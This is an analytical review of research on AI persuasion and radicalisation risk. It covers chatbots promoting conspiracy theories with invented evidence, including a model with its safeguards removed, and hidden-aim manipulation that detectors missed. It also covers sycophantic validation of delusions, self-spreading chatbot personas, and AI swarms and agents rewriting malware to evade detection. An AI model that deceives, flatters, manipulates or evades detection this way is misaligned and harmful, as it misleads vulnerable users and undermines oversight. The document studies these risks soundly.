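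The choice of topics is a bigger problem for judging catastrophic risk. For the first part of the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues picked policies with moderate public support so that opinion could move in both directions. These experiments didn't test arguments that a minority should be driven out of the country or that killing is justified. Most people would strongly disagree with such statements at the start, and they might reject the chatbot altogether. A small group who already half agreed might move a long way without visibly changing the average. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) separately tests whether chatbots can get people to act.

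Finally, the experiments included no opponent to argue against the AI. Even in the contest with experts, the human and the AI spoke to different listeners and never answered each other. In an election, voters would hear from both sides, and the effects of two equally good chatbots might largely cancel out. But someone who talks to a chatbot alone hears no opponent either, so in this respect the experiments may resemble private use more than a campaign.

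## Experiments on false beliefs and on action

A chatbot can change someone's mind about the minimum wage without misleading them, because reasonable people disagree about it. But a violent movement often depends on false beliefs, such as the rumour about the Southport killer that spread before the 2024 riots in England, and it also needs some believers to act on them.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

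The standard way to test a chatbot's effect on false beliefs comes from research on correcting them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, summarised each description in a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The participant then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which had seen their evidence and tried to argue them out of the belief. A control group chatted with the model about a neutral topic.

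Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In September 2026 the researchers issued corrected data, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The overall reduction in belief was still about 20%.

The change also lasted, with belief no higher two months after the first experiment than immediately after the conversation. By contrast, chatbots' effects on political opinions had faded by more than half within a month. This may be because people who learn that a piece of evidence is wrong have no reason to start trusting it again. But the effect was smallest among people who called their theory extremely important to their beliefs, at 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4.

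Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found that the method also works on beliefs that have been central to hatred of Jews for centuries. Fresh rumours are a harder test because little counter-evidence exists yet. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method soon after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, all 1,514 participants held conspiratorial beliefs about one of these events, and the chatbot admitted when there was too little evidence to draw a conclusion but still reduced belief. To prevent a riot, though, it would have to reach likely rioters within a few days, and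 they would have to be willing to talk to it.

### Talking people into them

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could also make people believe such theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each one a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

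The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had trained further to remove its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in the size of these effects was small enough to be due to chance, so the chatbot was not clearly more persuasive on average when it argued for the truth.

These figures compare ratings before and after the conversation, because the study had no control group. The lack of one probably makes little difference, since the control groups in the 2024 experiments lowered their ratings by only 1% and 3%.

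Very large shifts in belief were more often toward the truth. Belief fell by at least 40 points in 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory, and rose by that much in 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. The rating scale could also explain part of the gap. The average starting rating was 55, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40.

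For a risk that depends on small minorities, 7% is a lot of people. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The chatbot agreed and made up evidence. By the end, the participant was 99% confident and writing about the need to stand up to people in power.

Participants also liked the misleading chatbot better. They rated its arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. The researchers think this may be because the chatbot endorsed something participants already half believed, which is also part of a sycophantic chatbot's appeal. People who trusted AI more at the start were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Participants' politics made no detectable difference.

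Everyone in these experiments was uncertain, so we cannot tell from the results whether a chatbot could convert a firm sceptic or make a committed believer more certain. But uncertain people are an obvious target for a recruiter.

### Whether the false beliefs can be undone

After every misleading conversation, the participant talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The person who worried about aircraft ended at 10% belief.

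These were nearly ideal conditions for a correction. Participants first read that the AI might have given them false information, the correction came immediately, and the second chatbot could see the whole earlier conversation and the instructions behind it. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never find out, or may repeat the story to friends before being corrected. Because the researchers corrected every participant before they left, the experiments could not measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

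### Truthful instructions and refusals

The second experiment used GPT-4o with OpenAI's usual safeguards, which made almost no difference. When instructed to promote the theory, the chatbot tried to do so in 97% of conversations, and belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points.

For the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 23% to 6%, and the increase in belief shrank to 4.6 points. Arguing against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points. The researchers recruited these participants separately instead of randomly assigning people to the two sets of instructions, but debunking had a similar effect in both groups, which suggests that the groups were comparable.

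Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the chatbot did not argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the chatbot did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's. It persuaded people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would explain them. Checking its claims one at a time would not expose this, because most of them were true.

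In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four newer models, all with their normal safeguards and with permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it tried | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
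| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and sometimes openly refused. So a developer can build a capable model that rarely promotes conspiracy theories, although three of these four developers had not done so. Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok and was at least as persuasive, which fits the earlier finding that inventing information does not make a chatbot more convincing.

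A refusal protects people who use that company's chatbot, even when a customer gives it dishonest instructions. It does much less against an organised group, which can use a different model or, as in the first experiment, one with its safeguards removed.

### What people would say in public

Before and after the conversation, participants in the fourth experiment also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. The share of people who would publicly post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a chatbot argued against it. When a chatbot argued for the theory, that share rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and both increases could be due to chance. It did not clearly change with Gemini, and it fell with GPT-5.2. Even when the researchers counted only conversations in which the model followed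 its instructions, arguing against a theory changed the posts about three times as much as arguing for it.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, how careful they are depends on their audience. Followers of QAnon earned respect by elaborating on the theory, so a new convert would have good reason to post in their forums.

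### Whether manipulation makes a chatbot more effective

A chatbot can manipulate people by misleading them with carefully chosen facts, without using any of the crude tactics that a safety test might look for. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether the crude tactics matter in a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro after it was instructed to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal and orders not to deceive, but no instructions to use those tactics. The rest read cards that also favoured one side, so comparing the groups shows what a conversation adds to a one-sided text.

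The percentages below follow from the study's counts. The rows about switching include only people who began on the opposite side.

| Outcome | AI told to manipulate | AI given only the goal | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign a petition on it | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Switched investments | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Invested a cash bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
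| Switched supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Gave up part of a bonus for a trial supply | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The AI was most effective on investments and least effective on health. On health, it changed people's preferences only when it was instructed to manipulate them, and it did not detectably change their behaviour. Participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. The health cards it was compared with were also unusually convincing, which made it look weaker. A test in one domain is therefore a poor guide to how effective an AI will be in another.

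Results also may not carry over from one country to another. Indian participants differed from British and American ones on nearly every measure. They were more willing to sign or pay on policy and health, even though their existing views were less likely to strengthen. The same pattern appeared among people who read cards, so it may reflect local habits more than AI. Still, most experiments on AI persuasion use British or American participants, and the genocide in Rwanda and the expulsion of the Rohingya happened in very different societies.

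In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. People switched sides about equally often in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views. Views changed more when the AI blamed an out-group or made people doubt the institutions and individuals around them, both common tactics in extremist propaganda.

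These links are hard to interpret. The AI may have turned to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, in which case the tactics did not cause the failure. Another language model counted the tactics, and it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult examples. Such errors could hide a real relationship between the number of tactics and their success.

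A separate experiment supports the same conclusion, however. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as what to do about loneliness. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on it. The researchers applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or grading persuasion, and none of the scores tracked how far people's beliefs moved. They also cite work by Sabour and others in which a hidden aim alone moved people towards harmful choices almost as effectively as explicit psychological tactics did. Researchers therefore need to measure a chatbot's influence by its effect on people, because counting suspicious phrases does not reveal it.

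### From opinions to signatures

A person can report a new opinion without acting on it. In the election experiments, about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote, as did about one in 25 in the United States. But David Rand, who helped run the experiments, cautioned in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that how people intend to vote is not the same as how they actually vote.

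Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured actions directly in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A chatbot tried to get each person to sign a real petition, such as one against nuclear war or one for better treatment of pigs, without revealing that this was its aim. A signature counted only if the person opened a separate page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the campaign. A control group got the same chance to sign after chatting about a neutral topic.

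The conversation increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. In the first, it also increased donations to the campaign group by about 8 pence per person. These results are consistent with the result of the contest in which an AI raised more for charity than professional canvassers did.

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked whether the chatbots that changed the most opinions also collected the most signatures. They compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight strategies in the second. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first and 0.18 in the second, and neither was clearly different from zero.

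The correlation of 0.18 is weak evidence against a strong relationship because it is based on only eight strategies. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so even a strong relationship could have gone unnoticed. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

The results on giving people facts are stronger evidence that changing opinions and prompting action are separate processes. In the first experiment, telling a chatbot to give information about the issue had almost three times as much effect on support for the petition as the other instructions did (0.20 standard deviations compared with 0.07), but it produced no more signatures. In the second experiment, the same approach was the best of the eight at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign.

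| Strategy | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Free choice among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Helping the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Asking for a series of growing commitments | 20.6 |
| Giving facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Even the least effective strategy worked well. Most of the effect may have come from talking to someone about a cause and then asking them to act. If so, the choice of technique matters less than getting people into the conversation. The researchers think exposure may be the main obstacle outside a paid survey.

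### Sympathisers and converts

Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs replicating, but it matches the old political distinction between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters, and McCauley and Moskalenko's separate pyramids for opinion and action.

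For radicalisation, this could make the number of existing sympathisers more important than the number of people a chatbot can convert. Suppose 50,000 people in a country approve of violence for some cause, and 1% of them, or 500, act on it. If a chatbot won over another 5,000 who acted at the same rate, 50 more people would act. If it instead raised the rate among the original 50,000 from 1% to 2%, 500 more would.

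The modest attitude effects in most experiments do not set an upper limit on the danger. The experiments also cannot show that the danger is large, because signing a petition is very different from attacking someone. Someone who supports a petition may not have signed it only because they never saw it, whereas people who approve of violence but have never taken part usually face much stronger barriers, including fear of prison, reluctance to kill and the lack of a weapon or accomplices. A chatbot that can get people to sign a petition may be unable to overcome any of these barriers.

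People can come to violence gradually, through a series of small acts, which may answer that objection. The strategy of growing commitments works on the same principle, and a chatbot could keep it up for months. But in the experiment the steps were all verbal, took place within a single conversation of about seven minutes, and led to a legal act that takes a minute or two. Several other strategies did about as well without such steps.

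Experiments could close some of this gap by testing lawful acts that take more time or effort, such as giving up a weekend to campaign or going to a demonstration, but ethical limits prevent them from closing it entirely. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used imaginary posts in their study because they thought it unethical even to have participants publish a real one in favour of a conspiracy theory.

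## Long conversations, flattery and groups formed around chatbots

In those experiments, someone had told the chatbot to promote a theory or get people to sign a petition. In ordinary use, people mostly bring their own beliefs, and the risk is that the chatbot agrees with them for weeks, even though nobody meant it to persuade anyone.

### Why training on approval produces flattery

Chatbots become sycophantic partly because people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them. Developers use these ratings to train a preference model, which predicts what people will like, and then train the chatbot to score well with that model, so even a slight liking for agreement carries over to the chatbot. People also rate an answer by how they feel just after reading it, before they can know whether the advice was any good.

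In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too heavily. The company later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, flattered users. The models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than human respondents did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a quarrel. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

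### Effects on opinions and quarrels

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm one group's views on gun control and to question another's. A third group used the chatbot without special instructions, and a control group talked with it about cats and dogs.

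*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes an experiment in which an agreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while a disagreeable one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, so the experiment may overstate the effect of an ordinary conversation.

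The third experiment separated the effects of praise and information. People who talked to the agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable, so it may keep people talking while the one-sided facts change their views. Participants rated the agreeable chatbot as unbiased despite its slant.

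Cheng and colleagues tested whether flattery affects how people treat each other. In two experiments, participants imagined being in the wrong in a quarrel and read a single reply that either affirmed or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares people who got the flattering version with those who got the non-flattering version.

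| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel (804 people) | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply presented as human or AI (801) | +43% | −21% |
| Own quarrel, live chat (800) | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic test, at about 1.0 and 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not protect them.

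Some of these differences may come from the other chatbot, which could have made people more apologetic by criticising them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives, in an experiment with 1,099 people. A single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

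The same researchers ran one of the few experiments to last longer than a single session. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it every other day for three weeks. The flattered group's certainty in their beliefs stayed flat or fell slightly over that time, and did not differ significantly from the neutral group's. Their certainty should have risen if repeated agreement hardens beliefs.

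Their relationships with other people did change a little. The flattered group felt increasingly understood by the chatbot and became almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They also rated their real-life social interactions as less satisfying (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), though they spent as much time with others. This matters for radicalisation because friends who reject an extreme idea help protect people against it, and people who find time with friends less satisfying may listen to them less.

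The experiment did not test political or conspiratorial beliefs, and the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. A commercial chatbot that stores months of someone's suspicions could have a stronger effect.

### How a careful reasoner can end up wrong

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a mathematical model to ask whether flattery could mislead someone who weighs evidence correctly. Their simulated user considers two possibilities, one true and one false, and starts out thinking them equally likely. Each round has four steps:

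1. The user voices one of the two views, with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each of which favours the true view with probability 3/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it picks whatever best supports the view she voiced, and otherwise it picks at random.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

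If she assumes that the chatbot always picks at random, each report multiplies the odds of the view it favours by (3/5) ÷ (2/5), or 1.5. She therefore becomes over 99% sure of the false view once it has twelve more reports in its favour than the true one. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π and counted how many reached this point within 100 rounds. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that always flattered and could invent evidence.

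A chatbot that never lies can mislead her too. At least one of the two pieces of evidence favours the false view 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so a flattering chatbot can support that view in 64% of the rounds in which she voices it. An impartial chatbot would do so in 40%. If p is her belief in the false view, then

chance that the next report favours the false view = 0.4 + 0.24π(2p − 1)

When the chatbot always flatters (π = 1), this chance is more than one half once p exceeds about 71%. Three early reports for the false view are enough to raise p above that level, after which the conversation tends to push her further from the truth.

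The researchers also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be flattering her and estimates how often it does, and she was misled much less often. She could usually detect a chatbot that constantly made things up to please her, but it was harder for her to detect one that selected true facts to please her. A chatbot that reported only true facts misled her more effectively than one that invented them. This fits the experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which a chatbot told to be truthful could still promote conspiracy theories by leaving out context.

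The model shows that people can form false beliefs without being stupid or careless, but it cannot be used to estimate how often real people are misled. The simulated user never consults outside sources, such as newspapers or friends. The user also starts out thinking the false belief is 50% likely, though few people would give those odds to a claim such as that the world is an illusion. The risk falls if the user starts out more confident of the truth.

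Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. He followed his chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He later suspected the chatbot of flattering him, but his delusions kept growing, as sometimes happens to the informed user in the model. The ketamine may also have contributed to his delusions.

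### What usage data show

By early 2026 the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases, and Chandra and colleagues report that serious cases had been linked to at least 14 deaths. Like the files on convicted extremists, this collection can't be used to work out how common such cases are.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful patterns in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the researchers used language models to read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and a larger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort the user's beliefs. "Severe" meant that the chatbot had confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated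 information. The researchers also used the larger model to find signs that users had adopted false beliefs or acted on them.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.01% of messages contained such signs, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025). The technology newsletter Platformer converted OpenAI's rates into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

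| What the label describes | Rate | Number implied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 76,000 in every 100 million conversations |
| Claude: signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% of conversations | 48,000 in every 100 million conversations |
| ChatGPT: signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of users per week | 560,000 people |
| ChatGPT: signs of heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% of users per week | 1.2 million people |

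Sharma and colleagues suggest 100 million conversations a day as a conservative figure for a large chatbot. But applying Claude's rates to another product assumes that its users and replies are similar to Claude's.

Small labelling errors could change these figures a great deal. In tests on Claude conversations, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so "moderate" and "severe" counted as agreement. Labelling one harmless conversation in 1,300 as severe would produce the whole 0.076%. Other errors make the figures too low, because the first filter missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, and people who act on a delusion may never tell the chatbot. OpenAI's labels likewise describe what people typed and are not diagnoses.

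In the Claude conversations, distortion came mostly from the chatbot endorsing what users already believed, and rarely from it making things up. In one group of conversations, users described coincidences and technical faults as signs of surveillance, and the chatbot replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Most users asked for this validation and built on it, and their claims usually grew as the conversation continued. Some then ended relationships, moved home or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of those who acted expressed no regret.

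Some of these people had come to believe they had an enemy, which can contribute to violence. But the first filter also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so we can't use the study to estimate how many users were planning to hurt someone.

In a separate set of conversations, users gave higher ratings than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. The researchers also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the distorting answer higher. Training on approval can therefore reward replies that mislead people.

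### Groups formed around chatbot personas

Most of these users were alone with the chatbot, which limits what they could contribute to collective violence. But in 2025, some people with similar experiences found each other online. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez searched hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts for people affected by "AI psychosis". Many were posting on behalf of chatbot characters that claimed to be conscious and wrote at length about spirals. Lopez calls these characters "Spiral Personas".

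A persona can spread from one chatbot to another because a chatbot tends to continue in the style of the text it receives. If someone posts a passage in the persona's voice, another person can paste it into a different chatbot, which may take on the same persona. Passages that include appeals to share them will be copied more often, so the text can come to spread more easily without anyone designing it to.

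In replies to readers of the post, Lopez reported having recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. Similar groups existed on X, Facebook and Discord.

There is some evidence of loose coordination, since members shared forums, copied one another's passages and campaigned for AI rights. But much of the similarity between members could have arisen without contact, because many were talking to the same model. Lopez does not report a leader or a common plan. The shared passages amount to a way of recruiting people, though nobody has measured how many people who saw one went on to join.

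The evidence of harm is weaker still. Lopez writes that psychosis was the exception and that many cases were fairly benign, but considers most cases parasitic, a term Lopez uses only for personas that harm the user. That judgement rests on Lopez's own reading of public posts, without a comparison group. Lopez also chose not to analyse individual users' delusions in detail, partly to avoid exposing the users to hostility.

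One reader described months of having grandiose delusions and barely eating while using a chatbot persona. They were also short of sleep, and another reader replied that the account was textbook mania.

*The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post written with AI assistance, claims that users sent OpenAI employees death threats using text generated by GPT-4o. This would be a serious step towards violence, but the post is a weak, second-hand source.

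These groups also differ from extremist forums in having no obvious enemy. Lopez found that members were mostly hopeful and felt chosen for a new era, and one reader pointed out that the personas promoted cooperation and nonviolence. The personas' spread does not depend on that message, so one that promoted hatred could in principle spread the same way. But it would have to get past chatbots' safeguards and moderators' attempts to remove it, and Lopez's cases do not show whether it could.

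### Whether the chatbot or the illness came first

Several readers objected to the word "parasitic" because people choose to post these passages, perhaps out of misguided concern for a being they think is conscious. A similar objection applies to the usage data, because long conversations with a chatbot could be a symptom of mania. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep little, write a great deal and enjoy a listener who approves of everything. Some of any 800 million people will be psychotic or manic in a given week, and OpenAI's figures would include them even if ChatGPT had made no difference.

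People do seek out agreement. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. But agreement can still leave people who seek it worse off. The randomised experiments show that flattery can affect ordinary people who did not choose it, though the effects are modest and the researchers did not test people who were already close to a breakdown.

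In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, so if flattery causes delusions, new cases should have become rarer. Lopez's impression was that the persona groups were still growing, but more slowly than before August. This is weak evidence that flattery is a cause, because by then the press had also warned many users about the problem.

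Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) cites an argument by the *Financial Times*' data editor that chatbots instead tend to draw users towards mainstream and expert opinion. That is plausible, given how well chatbots talk people out of conspiracy theories. But as with recommendation feeds, an improvement in the average user could hide serious harm to a small minority.

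## Coordinated campaigns run with AI: the argument, simulations and field records

A government, party or hired firm could run thousands of AI accounts for one purpose and hide the link between them. Such a campaign would be planned, unlike the groups that formed around chatbot personas. In a January 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues make the fullest argument that these campaigns could damage democracies.

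### From botnets to swarms

A botnet is a set of automated social media accounts under one operator. Traditionally the operator wrote a message, scheduled many accounts to post it, and hoped the platform's algorithm would treat the activity as a sign of popularity. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that repetition also affects readers, who tend to rate a claim as truer once they have seen it several times. Platforms can easily spot identical posts, but a language model can now word the same claim in a thousand different ways.

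The accounts in a swarm reword messages, but they also coordinate and adapt to responses. In Schroeder and colleagues' full definition, they also keep their identities and memories over time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Such a swarm could map who talks to whom in a community, pick up its slang, and join long before the operator needs it there. It could also post many versions of a message and keep using the ones that draw replies.

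Labour used to limit coordinated campaigns. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people in 2016 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, or two or three per person.

### How a false consensus could change minds

The main mechanism Schroeder and colleagues describe is synthetic consensus. The campaign's accounts in unrelated communities argue for the same conclusion, each in its own community's terms, and like one another's posts. A real user then sees the view in several places, from people who seem to have nothing in common, and takes their agreement as evidence. The user may repeat the view to friends, who have no reason to suspect a campaign.

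Agreement is good evidence only when people reach their views independently. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts out 50% sure of a claim, and that each independent person who asserts it multiplies the odds by 1.5. After n such people,

odds = 1.5ⁿ

Ten people raise the odds to about 58 to 1, or 98% confidence. If one operator runs all ten accounts, they should count as at most one person, so the reader's confidence should not exceed 60%.

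Real readers are more suspicious than this, particularly of strangers, and grow more so as they learn how much AI text is online. Schroeder and colleagues list that suspicion as a separate harm, because people who doubt that anyone online is real may stop taking part in public debate. But the two harms partly exclude each other, since someone who assumes that most accounts are fake will not take their agreement as evidence. A swarm could still fool some people and make others distrustful, or fool the public first and discredit honest campaigners once it is exposed.

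A campaign could also do harm without changing anyone's opinion. Thousands of personas could abuse a journalist or an official in ways that look spontaneous, and the target might leave public life before anyone identified the campaign.

### What is documented and what is forecast

Sorting the steps of Schroeder and colleagues' argument by the evidence for each shows that the support thins out towards the end.

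| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI writes posts that pass as human and can persuade | Experiments and real campaigns |
| Groups of AI agents develop shared norms, which a committed minority can overturn | Games played by language models |
| Operators flood the web with text to influence future AI models | The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network seems to exist for this purpose |
| Thousands of AI personas coordinate with little supervision | Forecast |
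| Synthetic consensus shifts a whole public's opinion | Forecast |
| Doubt about courts and elections makes emergency rule acceptable | Forecast |

The evidence about the Pravda network mainly concerns its operators' intentions. They copy articles across hundreds of poorly designed websites that few people visit, so the sites seem to be meant for web crawlers.

Hackers have already come close to the fourth step. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until it went undetected. The human operator mostly stepped in to refine the workflow. Propagandists could use the same loop to replace accounts that a platform suspends. Changing opinions would be harder to automate because a propagandist's agents, unlike a hacker's, can't tell at once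 whether they have succeeded. They see likes and replies, which measure attention better than belief.

### AI agents that make other agents more extreme

Since researchers cannot release a swarm on a real public, some use language models in place of people. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent try to make another's beliefs more extreme. They created 3,309 personas for the target agent to play, each based on one respondent's answers to a large American survey. Both agents ran on a small open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters.

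The influencing agent first asked questions until it found a belief that mattered to the target. The target also picked from a list a belief it considered unimportant. In separate 30-turn conversations, the influencer tried to intensify one belief or the other. In control conversations, it discussed the same belief neutrally. Every five turns, the researchers asked the target how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would accept violent protest or go to war for the belief.

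To find out whether existing beliefs were easier to inflame, they calculated

Δ = (important belief, pushed − important belief, neutral) − (unimportant belief, pushed − unimportant belief, neutral)

The influencer had more effect on all six measures when it built on something the target already cared about (Δ was positive). Pushing an unimportant belief also raised every measure compared with neutral talk. The effect was weakest on acceptance of violent protest, which fell at first in both kinds of conversation. A small gap between them appeared only after about ten turns.

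The influencer also tried seven tactics, such as flattery, emotional support and unverified claims, on important beliefs. All of them worked, but none was best on every measure. Attacking a belief's opponents produced the greatest stated willingness to give time and accept violence.

The finding about existing beliefs fits the experiments in which chatbots collected most of their extra petition signatures from people who already sympathised. But the simulation adds little to that evidence, because role-playing models are a poor guide to how people behave. The important beliefs included "Retirement enhances quality of life" and the view that time outdoors is good for health, while the unimportant ones included a preference for mountains over beaches. Very few people would consider going to war over any of these, however long someone flattered them. A model's higher ratings of its willingness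 to do so probably continue the pattern of an increasingly heated conversation, and the model doesn't risk injury or give up money or time as a person would.

Seckin and colleagues tested whether the target was merely being agreeable by also asking about a related belief that the influencer had not discussed. That belief grew stronger too, while an unrelated one hardly moved. This makes random drift in the ratings less likely, but it does not rule out role-play, since a model playing someone who loves the outdoors should also express a love of fresh air.

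The answers also depended on wording. A different question about going to war triggered the model's safety training more often and gave different results. Two other open-weight models showed the same general pattern. Seckin and colleagues state that AI agents are not models of humans and that the study is not about human vulnerability. It is directly relevant to AI agents that act for people. For example, if someone's assistant can spend money, another agent might persuade it to do so.

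### Russian accounts in the 2016 American election

Russia's Internet Research Agency ran the best-known covert campaign on social media before language models could write convincing posts. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) estimated that 32 million American Twitter users could have seen the agency's posts in the eight months before the 2016 election. To find out whether the posts had any effect, they surveyed 1,496 users during the campaign and collected the posts of every account those users followed.

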